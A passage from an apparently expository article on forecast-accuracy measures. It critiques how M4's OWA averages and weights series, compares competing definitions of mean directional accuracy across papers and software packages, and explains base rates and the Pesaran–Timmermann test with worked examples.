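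Castle and colleagues argue that the test finds seasonality too often. It assumes that a series has little correlation at shorter lags, but most M4 series are strongly correlated from one period to the next. For example, if a quarterly series rises by the same amount every quarter for 20 years, its correlations at lags of one to four quarters are 0.96, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.85. R is then about 9.4, far above the cutoff, although the series has no seasonal pattern.

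The mistake is harmless here because all four seasonal factors come out as 1. On a noisy series, the factors would differ from 1 by chance and add noise to Naive2's forecasts. This would tend to raise Naive2's errors and make other methods look better by comparison. Castle and colleagues get fewer false detections by applying the test to changes in the logarithm of the series.

### Why the order of averaging matters

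OWA divides one average by another. Dividing first and averaging afterwards can reverse the verdict, as these two series show:

| | Series A | Series B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2's MASE | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Model's MASE | 3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Model's MASE / Naive2's MASE | 0.75 | 1.6 | 1.18 |

The ratio of the averages is 1.9 / 2.25 = 0.84, so the model looks 16% better than Naive2. The average of the ratios is 1.18, so the model looks 18% worse. The geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, is √(0.75 × 1.6) = 1.10, so the model looks 10% worse.

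The ratio of averages is really a weighted average of the ratios, with Naive2's errors as the weights:

(4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1.6) / (4 + 0.5) = 0.84

Series A has eight times the weight of series B because Naive2's MASE is eight times as high on A. OWA therefore favours methods that do well on series where Naive2 does badly.

This has a large effect in M4 because MASE is much higher for some frequencies than for others. We can calculate each frequency's share of the total by multiplying its average MASE by its number of series. For Castle and colleagues' method Cardt, yearly series make up 23% of the series but contribute 45% of the total, while monthly series make up 48% and contribute 28%. Reducing every yearly error by 10% would therefore lower Cardt's overall MASE by 4.5%, compared with 2.8% for the same improvement on monthly series. These weights depend largely on the choice of m and the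 length of the horizon, and have little to do with how much anyone needs yearly forecasts.

The sMAPE half of OWA also hides an unequal weighting of the series. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* describes how the organisers added a constant to some series so that their minimum was 10, which avoided negative or near-zero values. This lowers every method's sMAPE on those series, so they add less to the averages and have less influence on the ranking.

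### Why the organisers compute OWA only once

The organisers knew they could have calculated a ratio for each series, but they argued that computing OWA once, for the whole sample, makes it "more indicative and robust" than measures based on relative errors.

A simple example justifies the concern about robustness. Suppose a model's MASE is 10% lower than Naive2's on 99 series out of 100. On the last series, Naive2 happens to be almost exact, with a MASE of 0.01, and the model has a MASE of 0.5. If Naive2's MASE is 1 on all the other series, the ratio of averages is 0.90. The average of the ratios is 1.39, because the last series contributes a ratio of 50. The model therefore looks worse than Naive2, even though it was better on 99 series and both methods did well on the last one. The geometric mean of the ratios is much less affected, at 0.94. If Naive2's error on a series is exactly zero,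 the ratio is undefined.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* similarly objects to relative errors in general because they have an undefined mean and infinite variance. That problem is most severe when each ratio compares two single errors. A ratio for a whole series is safer because its denominator is close to zero only if Naive2 is nearly exact in every period of the horizon, which is rarer but can happen when a series stops changing.

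Still, some tasks need a score for each series. In a 2020 study of why some combinations of methods did better than others in M4, Lichtendahl and Winkler introduced a series-level OWA:

Series-level OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / Naive2's sMAPE + MASE / Naive2's MASE)

Here all four scores come from the same series. *Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (Felici and Sudoso, 2023) uses this per-series score to train a neural network that sets the weights for nine standard forecasting methods. The paper also uses the score to rank the methods on each series, then tests whether the differences in average rank are larger than chance would explain. OWA can't be used for either purpose because it is defined only for a whole collection of series.

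They report both scores for several methods, including a simple average of the nine forecasts and FFORMA, the runner-up in M4. FFORMA, developed by Montero-Manso and colleagues, uses 42 statistical features of each series to set the weights for the nine methods.

| M4 series | Simple average: OWA | Simple average: mean series-level OWA | FFORMA: OWA | FFORMA: mean series-level OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
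| Yearly | 0.949 | 1.204 | 0.799 | 0.996 |
| Quarterly | 0.916 | 0.955 | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Monthly | 0.911 | 0.952 | 0.858 | 0.905 |

On yearly series, the simple average is 5% better than Naive2 by OWA but 20% worse by the mean series-level OWA, and FFORMA's 20% advantage almost disappears. A few very large ratios could make the simple average look worse than Naive2 by the series-level mean even if it beat Naive2 on most yearly series.

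The exact figures may be unreliable, because the columns in Felici and Sudoso's table are inconsistent with each other. On yearly data, their network has an average sMAPE 17% lower than FFORMA's and an average MASE 2% lower. Its OWA must therefore be at least about 2% lower, because OWA divides both methods' scores by the same numbers. But the table gives 0.794 for the network and 0.799 for FFORMA, a difference of only 0.6%. On their hourly traffic data, the simple average also goes from better than the benchmark, with an OWA of 0.975, to worse, with a mean series-level OWA of 1.105.

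### Means and medians

Egrioglu and Fildes object to an earlier step in the calculation, the averaging across series. Box plots of the sMAPE and MASE values show that most series have fairly small errors and a minority have very large ones. Egrioglu and Fildes argue that the mean describes the centre of such a skewed distribution poorly, and that the organisers should have used the median. For FFORMA on yearly series, for instance, the median MASE in their table is 2.144, while Felici and Sudoso report a mean of 3.085.

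They recalculated OWA for the ten best methods using medians for both the method and Naive2. The table shows the first five.

| Method | Place in M4 | Median sMAPE | Median MASE | OWA from medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 1 | 6.265% | 0.933 | 0.8048 |
| FFORMA | 2 | 6.259% | 0.932 | 0.8037 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3 | 6.361% | 0.927 | 0.8082 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 4 | 6.356% | 0.940 | 0.8136 |
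| Fiorucci and Louzada | 5 | 6.303% | 0.948 | 0.8135 |

FFORMA replaces Smyl's method as the winner, but its score is better by only 0.0011, or about 0.1%. Egrioglu and Fildes don't estimate how much of this gap could be due to chance. Castle and colleagues give a reason to doubt such small differences. When they scored simple methods on yearly data, moving the test period by a few years sometimes changed the rankings. The scores varied about as much in M4, which had 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, which had 645.

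The rest of the ranking also changed little. The methods in fourth and fifth place swapped, as did those in eighth and tenth, and the other four below the top two kept their places. Egrioglu and Fildes nevertheless conclude that the rankings "dramatically changed". Their case is stronger for sMAPE alone, where Jaganathan and Prakash fall from second place to fifth and the correlation between the mean and median rankings is 0.77.

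They also say that the sMAPE rankings for monthly, weekly and hourly data changed completely, because the correlations between the mean and median rankings were not statistically significant. This doesn't follow, because with only ten methods even a fairly strong correlation can fail to reach significance. The monthly correlation, 0.745, should count as significant at the 5% level under the usual test for ten pairs of ranks.

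Whether the mean misleads depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose two methods have these MASEs on five series:

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 | Series 4 | Series 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Method D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.28 |

C does better on the median because it is slightly more accurate on a typical series, but D does better on the mean because it avoids the very large error on series 5. A company that has to forecast all five products would usually prefer D, because large errors cost it money as well as small ones. If costs are proportional to errors, the total cost is proportional to the mean error multiplied by the number of series, however skewed the errors are.

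This defence of the mean is weaker because a unit of MASE doesn't represent the same harm on every series. A MASE of 10 can reflect a serious failure, or a history that changed so little that an ordinary error gets a high score. M4's series are anonymous, so nobody can tell which. The median is therefore a sensible check, because a few series with inflated scores have little effect on it.

But the median also has hidden weights. The median MASE of Smyl's method is 0.933 across all of M4, 2.142 on yearly series and 0.693 on monthly ones. Most yearly series are therefore well above the overall median, and cutting the MASE of one of them from 3 to 2 would leave that median unchanged. Yearly series thus have very little influence on the median, though they have a lot on the mean.

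Both versions of OWA also hide large differences between types of data. Smyl's method, which won the competition, has a median-based OWA of 1.060 on daily series, so it did worse than Naive2 there. Pawlikowski and colleagues' method scored 0.710 on the same series. Daily data make up only 4% of M4, so these results barely affect the total. According to the University of Nicosia, the organisers published the results for each frequency and domain, along with separate sMAPE and MASE figures.

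An overall score also doesn't show how often a method is the best choice. Egrioglu and Fildes counted the series on which each of the ten methods had the lowest sMAPE. Smyl's method had the largest share, but it was only 18.5% of the series. The method with the second-largest share, 14.2%, finished tenth in the competition, so it must have done worse than its rivals on many of the remaining series.

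### What the equal weights rest on

The organisers reported a correlation of about 0.90 between sMAPE and MASE. This is expected because both start from the same absolute errors, and on a single series the relative sMAPE is usually close to the relative MASE. The two components of OWA differ mainly in how they weight each series. sMAPE gives more weight to series whose errors are large relative to their level, and MASE to series whose errors are large relative to their past changes.

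sMAPE and MASE are highly correlated, so OWA does not combine two independent pieces of evidence. The organisers used both because they can still rank methods differently. For example, Jaganathan and Prakash came second on average sMAPE but fourth on OWA, because MASE makes up half of OWA.

Neither the correlation nor any theory implies that the weights should be equal. The weights affect which method ranks higher only when the two measures disagree, and the "equal" weights in OWA depend on Naive2's scores. With the figures from the organisers' illustration, lowering sMAPE by one percentage point improves OWA as much as lowering MASE by 1.91 / 13.56 = 0.14. A different benchmark would change this figure.

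This can change which method ranks first. Suppose method E has an sMAPE of 12.0% and a MASE of 1.60, while method F has 12.4% and 1.55. The table shows their OWAs with Naive2 as the benchmark and with an invented alternative.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's sMAPE | Benchmark's MASE | OWA of E | OWA of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 13.56% | 1.91 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Alternative | 15.00% | 1.80 | 0.8444 | 0.8439 |

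E beats F when the benchmark is Naive2, and F beats E when it is the alternative, although neither method's forecasts have changed. Such reversals happen only when the methods' scores are close, as those of the leading methods in M4 often were. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention for a competition that has to announce a winner, as long as everyone knows the rule in advance, but it doesn't justify treating a difference in the third decimal place as a difference in quality.

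### How researchers use OWA now

OWA is still common in papers that test new methods on M4. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) uses the original formula on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series, none with more than 20 years of history. On the quarterly data, its network had the second-lowest average MASE but ranked third on OWA.

An OWA computed on a subset of the M4 series is not directly comparable with the published M4 results, because the Naive2 averages in its denominators come from that subset. Two papers that use different subsets can both report an OWA of 0.90 "on M4", but those scores are not directly comparable either.

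Newer benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models mostly combine relative errors in other ways. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built *GIFT-Eval* from 23 data sets with about 144,000 series, about 100,000 of them from M4. They report results over 97 configurations, each a combination of data set, frequency and horizon. M4's 48,000 monthly series form one of these configurations, so they don't dominate the result as they do in OWA.

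The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) describes the standard way to summarise errors on *GIFT-Eval*. This method divides the error on each data set by the seasonal naive forecast's error, then takes a shifted geometric mean of the ratios. This means adding a constant to each ratio before taking the geometric mean and subtracting it from the result, which prevents a ratio close to zero from dominating.

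Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach in *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. For each task, they divide the model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. Their skill score is

Skill score = 1 − geometric mean of the ratios

A positive score means the model beats the benchmark. A perfect forecast would score 1 if there were no limits on the ratios, but Shchur and colleagues replace any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. If a model matches the benchmark on 99 tasks and has a ratio of 100 on the last one, the geometric mean is 1.05, whereas the ordinary average would be 1.99.

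Shchur and colleagues also prefer the geometric mean because ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel out, which they don't in an ordinary average. Suppose model G has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks, and model H has errors of 2 and 2. G's errors divided by H's are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so G looks 25% worse than H. H's errors divided by G's are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so H looks 25% worse than G. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

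For the same reason, the choice of benchmark doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean, as long as no ratio reaches the limits. Changing the benchmark multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same number. A ranking by OWA can change with the benchmark, as the example of E and F shows.

Before these benchmarks, Davydenko and Fildes proposed the geometric mean of ratios of MAEs in 2013 as an alternative to MASE, as Egrioglu and Fildes note. However, it treats equal proportional changes as equally important regardless of the size of the error, so halving a negligible error on an easy task fully offsets doubling a serious error on a hard one. *fev-bench* limits this by averaging the errors of all the series in a task before calculating the ratio. Within a task, it works like one half of OWA, and the geometric mean applies only between tasks.

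*fev-bench* also evaluates point forecasts with MASE alone, whereas OWA combines two measures. Shchur and colleagues warn against mixing conflicting measures within a task, because they can favour different forecasts and leave it unclear what a model should aim for.

They report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models in which a model has the lower error. Ties count as half a win. The win rate ignores the size of the differences and can change when someone adds a new model, so it supplements the skill score. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) also uses both scores, but with the plain naive forecast as the benchmark.

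Shchur and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty in comparisons between two models. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the scores. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If one model's advantage disappears in many of these samples, the advantage depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Researchers could apply the same procedure to the series in M4 to check whether a lead as small as FFORMA's 0.0011 would persist across samples.

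## Mean directional accuracy and its competing definitions

In the worked example, the trend model has an OWA of 2.53, far worse than the naive forecast's 1, even though only the trend model correctly forecast a rise. Mean directional accuracy (MDA) is the share of forecasts that get the direction of change right, so it counts the trend model's forecast as correct. Economists use MDA when a decision depends mainly on direction, as when a central bank wants to know whether inflation will rise or fall.

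Researchers disagree about which starting point to use when measuring a change. At least three formulas are called mean directional accuracy (MDA), and they can produce very different scores for the same forecasts.

### Three formulas with one name

All three formulas use the sign function, sign(x), which is 1 if x is positive, −1 if x is negative and 0 if x is zero. They also use an indicator, 1[…], which is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. As in the sMAPE formula, yₕ and fₕ are the actual value and the forecast h periods after the origin, and y₀ is the last known value.

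The origin definition measures both changes from the last known value:

MDA = (1 / H) × Σ 1[sign(yₕ − y₀) = sign(fₕ − y₀)]

The previous-value definition measures both changes from the actual value one period earlier:

MDA = (1 / H) × Σ 1[sign(yₕ − yₕ₋₁) = sign(fₕ − yₕ₋₁)]

The path definition compares the change in the actual values with the change between successive forecasts:

MDA = (1 / (H − 1)) × Σ 1[sign(yₕ − yₕ₋₁) = sign(fₕ − fₕ₋₁)]

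The first two sums start at h = 1. The third starts at h = 2, because the first forecast has no earlier forecast to compare it with.

Published papers call each of these formulas "mean directional accuracy". *Neural Forecasting at Scale* (Chatigny, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the origin definition to test neural networks on M4. *On options-driven realized volatility forecasting* (2026) uses the previous-value definition, and *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility* (2026), a study of Australian electricity prices, uses the path definition. Directional symmetry, another common statistic, also follows the path definition, because it is the percentage of periods in which the actual and predicted series move in the same direction.

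The next table applies all three to the worked example, in which the series is 100 at the origin and then goes to 101, 102, 101 and 103.

| Definition | Change in | Period 7 | Period 8 | Period 9 | Period 10 | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Actual value | +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 | |
| | Naive forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/4 |
| | Trend model | +4 | +6 | +7 | +8 | 4/4 |
| Previous value | Actual value | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | |
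| | Naive forecast | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1/4 |
| | Trend model | +4 | +5 | +5 | +7 | 3/4 |
| Path | Actual value | | +1 | −1 | +2 | |
| | Naive forecast | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/3 |
| | Trend model | | +2 | +1 | +1 | 2/3 |

The trend model wins under every definition, but its score ranges from 67% to 100%, and the naive forecast's ranges from 0% to 25%.

### What each definition measures

The origin definition tests whether a forecaster knew that the series would be higher or lower than it was when the forecast was made. Its weakness is that results for different horizons overlap. For a random walk with normally distributed, zero-mean steps, the directions from the origin after 17 and 18 periods agree 92% of the time. Eighteen correct directions from one origin are therefore much weaker evidence than 18 from separate origins.

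The previous-value definition works well for forecasts one period ahead, where the previous value is the value at the origin and the two definitions are identical. For longer horizons, it compares the forecast with a value the forecaster did not know. The naive forecast's only hit in the table is in period 9, when the series fell from 102 to 101. The forecast of 100 was below 102, so it counts as predicting a fall, although the forecaster in period 6 predicted no change.

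This can give a flat line a respectable score. On a random walk with no ties, a naive forecast from a fixed origin misses in the first period and is right about half the time afterwards, so its expected MDA is (H − 1) / 2H. That is 42% for a horizon of six and 47% for a horizon of 18. If the values instead vary independently around a fixed level, the flat line scores higher. After the first period, it gets a hit whenever the previous value is the highest or lowest of the origin, previous and new values, which happens two-thirds of the time.

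The path definition tests whether the forecasts rise and fall when the series does. *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics* (2026) uses it alongside MAE, and points out that a forecast can be wrong by any amount and still score perfectly. Suppose a series is 101, 102, 103, 104. Forecasts of 201, 202, 203 and 204 miss by 100 every time but get all three changes right. If the forecasts are instead 102, 101, 104 and 103, each misses by only 1, but the errors reverse the direction of two of the three changes.

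The differences between the definitions grow with the horizon. Suppose a random walk has normally distributed steps with a mean of +0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who knows this minimizes expected absolute error by projecting a rise of 0.25 per period from the origin. The table shows how often this forecast gets the direction right.

| Periods ahead | Origin | Previous value | Path |
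|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 59.9% | |
| 4 | 69.1% | 51.1% | 59.9% |
| 9 | 77.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 84.1% | 50.5% | 59.9% |

Under the origin definition, the forecast is right more often at longer horizons because the upward drift accumulates faster than the random steps, which partly cancel out. Under the path definition, the forecast always predicts a rise and is right in about 60% of periods. Under the previous-value definition, even the best possible forecast soon barely beats chance. By then the series has usually moved some distance from the forecast, and whether it is above or below depends mostly on past random steps, which don't affect the next one. The previous-value definition is therefore a poor choice for forecasts several periods ahead from a fixed origin.

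### Naive forecasts updated every period

If a forecaster updates the naive forecast every period, the forecasts for periods 7 to 10 in the worked example become 100, 101, 102 and 101.

Under the previous-value definition, the predicted change is always zero, because each forecast equals the previous actual value. If a correct "no change" counts as a hit, the score is the share of periods in which the series didn't move. The worked example has no such periods, so the score is 0/4.

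Under the path definition, the same forecasts appear to predict rises and falls. The forecast for period t is y(t − 1) and the one before it was y(t − 2), so the change between them is

y(t − 1) − y(t − 2)

The change in the naive forecast equals the last actual change in the series, so the formula treats the naive forecast as a prediction that the series will repeat its last move. In the worked example, the forecasts change by +1, +1 and −1 in periods 8 to 10, while the series changes by +1, −1 and +2, so the score is 1/3.

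On a random walk whose steps are equally likely to go up or down, the last move doesn't help to predict the next one, so the expected score is 50%. More generally, if each step is independent and goes up with probability p and down otherwise, two consecutive steps match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Repeating the last move's direction has an expected score of 52% if the steps are independent and the probability of a rise, p, is 0.6. If the steps are not independent, the score can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The worked example's history, 96, 98, 97, 99, 98, 100, reverses direction every period, so repeating the last move would have been wrong every time. On a series that rises every period, it would always be right.

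Predicting a repeat of the last move can be a useful benchmark if the researcher chooses it deliberately. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) uses it under the name "persistence baseline", alongside a benchmark that always predicts the more common direction. But if one table lists an MDA of 50% for the naive forecast and another lists 0%, the underlying forecasts may be identical.

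### Ties

A tie occurs when the predicted or actual change is exactly zero. Ties strongly affect the naive forecast's score because it always predicts no change.

The three formulas above count a forecast as a hit if the two signs are equal, including a correct "no change". Other researchers multiply the predicted change by the actual change. The product is positive if both have the same sign, negative if they have opposite signs, and zero if there is a tie. Egrioglu and Fildes count a hit only if the product is above zero, so a tie is always a miss. *A new hybrid approach for crude oil price forecasting* (2020) counts a hit if the product is zero or more, so a tie is always a hit. *How does node centrality in a financial network affect asset price prediction?* (2023) uses the same rule for share prices.

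There are at least two other approaches. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026), which forecasts market prices, leaves out all cases where the price didn't move. The study of the US–Canadian dollar exchange rate divides outcomes into "up" and "not up", which puts an unchanged rate in the same class as a fall.

The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical series that rises in four periods, falls in three and stays the same in three. It compares the naive forecast, updated every period, with a model that always predicts a rise from the latest value.

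| Rule | Naive forecast | Always predicting a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Signs must be equal | 30% | 40% |
| Product must be above zero | 0% | 40% |
| Product must be zero or more | 100% | 70% |
| Leave out periods with no actual change | 0% | 57% |
| "Up" or "not up" | 60% | 40% |

Depending on the definition, the naive forecast gets anything from the lowest possible score to the highest. Counting every tie as a hit is the hardest rule to defend, because it gives a perfect score to a forecast that never predicts a direction. Oil prices seldom stay exactly the same, so the rule probably made little difference to the models' scores in the crude oil paper. Still, none of those models could have beaten a one-step naive forecast on this measure.

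Leaving out periods with no change has a different drawback. The measure then doesn't penalize a model for predicting a small rise when the series stays still, or reward one for correctly predicting no change. This is reasonable if the user only wants to know the direction of a move, but not if predicting quiet periods is also useful.

Testing for exactly zero change can also fail on a computer, because rounding may turn a change of zero into a tiny positive or negative number. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* therefore treats any change of up to 0.000001 as no change. The right tolerance depends on the units, because a change that is negligible for a share price could be large for an interest rate written as a fraction.

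### What different software packages calculate

Software packages also disagree about the formula. The manual page fabletools' *Directional accuracy measures* describes an MDA function for the programming language R. Its source code, *R/accuracy.R*, subtracts the forecast error from the actual change:

(yₕ − yₕ₋₁) − (yₕ − fₕ) = fₕ − yₕ₋₁

This is the predicted change under the previous-value definition. The code calculates changes only within the test period, so it drops the first forecast. With a single forecast origin, the forecaster knew the previous value only for that first forecast.

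The function also lets users choose a reward for hits and a penalty for misses:

Score = (reward − penalty) × share of hits + penalty

With the default reward of 1 and penalty of 0, the score is the share of hits. If the user changes the penalty to −1, the score runs from −1 to 1, and a hit rate of 50% gives 0. These settings don't affect the ranking of methods as long as the reward is higher than the penalty. They also treat all hits alike. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2011), which the manual cites, argues for also taking the size of the actual moves into account.

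Another R function, etalonnage's *R/mda.R*, has almost the same name but uses the path definition. If we give both functions a long run of one-step naive forecasts of a random walk without ties, fabletools returns 0% and etalonnage returns about 50%.

In Python, Yohou's *MeanDirectionalAccuracy* also uses the path definition, but it calculates the changes separately for each forecast origin, so it doesn't treat a series of one-step naive forecasts as predictions that the last move will repeat. A naive forecast from a fixed origin can score 0 without predicting any direction, so the documentation's statement that 0 means all the directional predictions were wrong is misleading in that case.

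The Python package ds_utils lets the user choose the starting point and the treatment of ties. By default, it uses the previous actual value and leaves out periods with no actual change. Users can instead count a correct "no change" as a hit, or count every period without a change as a miss. If they supply the value at the origin as the starting point, the calculation follows the origin definition.

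These choices produce different results for the worked example:

| Software and settings | Definition | Naive forecast | Trend model |
|---|---|---|---|
| fabletools | Previous value, first period dropped | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| ds_utils, default | Previous value, first period dropped | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| ds_utils, starting from the origin | Origin | 0/4 | 4/4 |
| Yohou | Path | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| etalonnage | Path | 0/3 | 2/3 |

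AutoTS, a Python package that selects forecasting models automatically, avoids some of the confusion by using separate names. Its "origin directional accuracy" follows the origin definition, while its MDA function compares patterns of change along the path. The MDA function puts the last historical value in front of both the actual values and the forecasts, so the first period counts too, and the trend model would score 3/4 instead of 2/3. A similar function, "contour", counts a rising forecast as a match when the actual value is unchanged. By default, direction has little influence on which model AutoTS selects, because sMAPE has a weight of 5 in the overall score, while contour has 0.01 and origin directional accuracy 0.001.

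The spreadsheet tool NumXL gives the previous-value formula but divides by the number of data points, N. A series of N values has only N − 1 changes, and the documentation doesn't explain how NumXL treats the first period. The divisor could matter on short test periods, since two hits are 67% of three changes but 50% of four data points.

### Two rankings of the same M4 methods

The choice of definition may also affect results on real data. Egrioglu and Fildes used the previous-value definition to calculate directional accuracy for the ten best methods in M4. Chatigny and colleagues later applied the origin definition to the published forecasts of some of the same methods. Both studies included Smyl's winning method, ES-RNN, which combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network.

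| Method | Place in M4 | Egrioglu and Fildes (previous value) | Chatigny and colleagues (origin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl (ES-RNN) | 1 | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| FFORMA | 2 | 55.2% | 63.7% |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues | 3 | 54.1% | 62.6% |

Smyl's method is ahead of FFORMA by 0.6 percentage points in one calculation and behind by 0.5 points in the other. All three methods score 7 to 9 points higher under the origin definition. We would expect this if many M4 series have trends, because trends become easier to detect from the origin as the horizon grows.

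Changing the starting point can reverse the ranking of two sets of forecasts. Suppose a series goes from 100 to 102 and then to 101. Under the origin definition, forecasts of 101 and 103 are right both times, while forecasts of 101 and 99 are right only once. Under the previous-value definition, these scores are reversed.

The two M4 calculations also differ in other ways, including how they treat ties, so the starting point may not be the whole explanation. Chatigny and colleagues credit a correct "no change", while Egrioglu and Fildes don't. The naive forecast gets a hit only when the actual value equals the value at the origin. It scored 3.2% in Chatigny and colleagues' calculation, so such ties must make up about 3.2% of the results, which is several times the gap between the two methods. FFORMA might gain more from these ties than Smyl's method, because its nine component methods could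 all predict exactly no change for a series that has been constant, whereas a neural network is less likely to reproduce the last value exactly.

The choice of average is a less likely explanation. Egrioglu and Fildes give every series the same weight, as OWA does. If we instead weight their results for each frequency by the number of forecasts, Smyl's method scores 55.6% and FFORMA 55.2%, so the order stays the same. FFORMA leads only on quarterly data (by 0.6 points) and daily data (by 0.1), so an average would have to give those series much more weight to put FFORMA ahead.

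How the first forecast is handled could also matter. Egrioglu and Fildes's formula uses the previous actual value for each forecast, but they don't specify whether they used the last historical value for the first forecast or dropped that forecast, as fabletools does. Dropping it would remove one result in six for yearly series.

Chatigny and colleagues conclude that the best methods don't differ significantly in MDA, and suggest that anyone who mainly wants to know the direction from the origin could start with the fastest. The reversal supports their caution about the order of the top two. To find out how much of the reversal comes from the definition, someone would have to score the same forecasts with both formulas, using the same tie rule, averaging and periods.

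## Separating directional skill from trend and luck

The trend model in the worked example gets every direction right under the origin definition. But a rule that always predicts a rise would also score 100%, because all four actual values are above the origin value of 100. So the score doesn't show that the model found anything beyond an upward trend.

### Base rates and excess directional accuracy

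The common benchmark of 50%, the expected score of a coin toss, is too low for judging directional accuracy when one direction occurs more often than the other. If 70% of changes are upward, a forecaster who always predicts a rise scores 70% without using any data. Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, compare such a forecaster to a stopped clock.

The base rate is the directional accuracy of always predicting the more common direction. Excess directional accuracy is a method's directional accuracy minus the base rate on the same cases. If the base rate is 70%, a model that scores 66% has an excess of −4 percentage points, although it beats a coin toss by 16 points.

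When rises are more common, a model's score can differ from the base rate only through the falls it predicts. Each correct prediction of a fall gains a hit, and each incorrect one loses a hit. Leaving ties aside,

Excess directional accuracy = (correct predicted falls − incorrect predicted falls) / number of forecasts

A model therefore beats the base rate only if more than half of the falls it predicts actually happen.

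If a series drifts upward, its base rate under the origin definition increases with the horizon, which can make directional accuracy misleading. For example, in *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested a model that combines a neural network with decision trees on the shares of 14 large US companies. Its directional accuracy reached 97.6% at the longest horizon.

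| Trading days ahead | Model | Always predicting a rise | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −2.9 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −8.0 |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% | −6.3 |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.2 |

The model's accuracy rises by about 40 points from the first row to the last, but it never exceeds the base rate. Mostafa and colleagues report this comparison and warn against treating directional accuracy as evidence of skill.

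The neural network alone scored 40.1% at 30 days, which they describe as below random chance. A rule that always predicts a fall would also score 40.1%, since 59.9% of the returns were positive. On 12 of the 14 shares, the accuracies of the neural network alone and the decision trees alone add up to exactly 100%, most likely because one model always predicted a rise on those shares and the other always predicted a fall.

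The base rate benefits from hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which direction will be more common. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 62% of the time on average, and in 100 tosses 54%. On a short test, a model can therefore have a negative excess solely because of this hindsight. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the direction beforehand. For share prices, they usually choose "always up".

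### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

A forecast can contain useful information about direction and still score below the base rate. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, introduced a test of whether predicted and actual directions are related. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions with these results:

| | Actual rise | Actual fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
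| Predicted rise | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Predicted fall | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The hit rate P is (48 + 18) / 100 = 0.66, and the base rate is 0.70.

The first step is to find the hit rate we would expect if the predictions had nothing to do with the outcomes. Let p be the share of actual rises and q the share of predicted rises. If the two are independent, a predicted rise coincides with an actual rise with probability pq, and a predicted fall with an actual fall with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected hit rate is

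P* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

This equals 50% only if p or q is 0.5. A forecaster who predicts rises at random 60% of the time would expect to score 54% here.

The actual hit rate is higher by 0.12. The second step is to compare this difference with its standard error. For n forecasts, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, give the formulas as

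V(P) = P*(1 − P*) / n

V(P*) = [(2p − 1)² q(1 − q) + (2q − 1)² p(1 − p)] / n + 4pq(1 − p)(1 − q) / n²

PT = (P − P*) / √(V(P) − V(P*))

V(P) is the variance of the hit rate if the directions are independent. V(P*) is the variance of the expected hit rate, which varies from sample to sample because p and q do. The test subtracts V(P*) from V(P) because chance variation in p and q affects P and P* alike, and so cancels out of P − P*.

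In the example, V(P) is 0.54 × 0.46 / 100 = 0.002484 and V(P*) is 0.000488. The standard error is √0.001996 = 0.0447, so PT = 0.12 / 0.0447 = 2.69.

If the directions are independent and there are many forecasts, PT follows the standard normal distribution. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*, a guide for spreadsheet users, treats the test as one-tailed, so only an unusually high hit rate counts as evidence of skill. The 5% cutoff is then 1.645, and a value of 2.69 or more would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

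The forecasts therefore contain information about direction, even though they score 4 points below the base rate. The series fell after 45% of predicted falls (18 of 40) and 20% of predicted rises. Someone deciding how much insurance to buy could use that difference. But a rise was more likely than a fall after either prediction, so always predicting a rise would get the most hits.

### Why the test fails for a constant forecast

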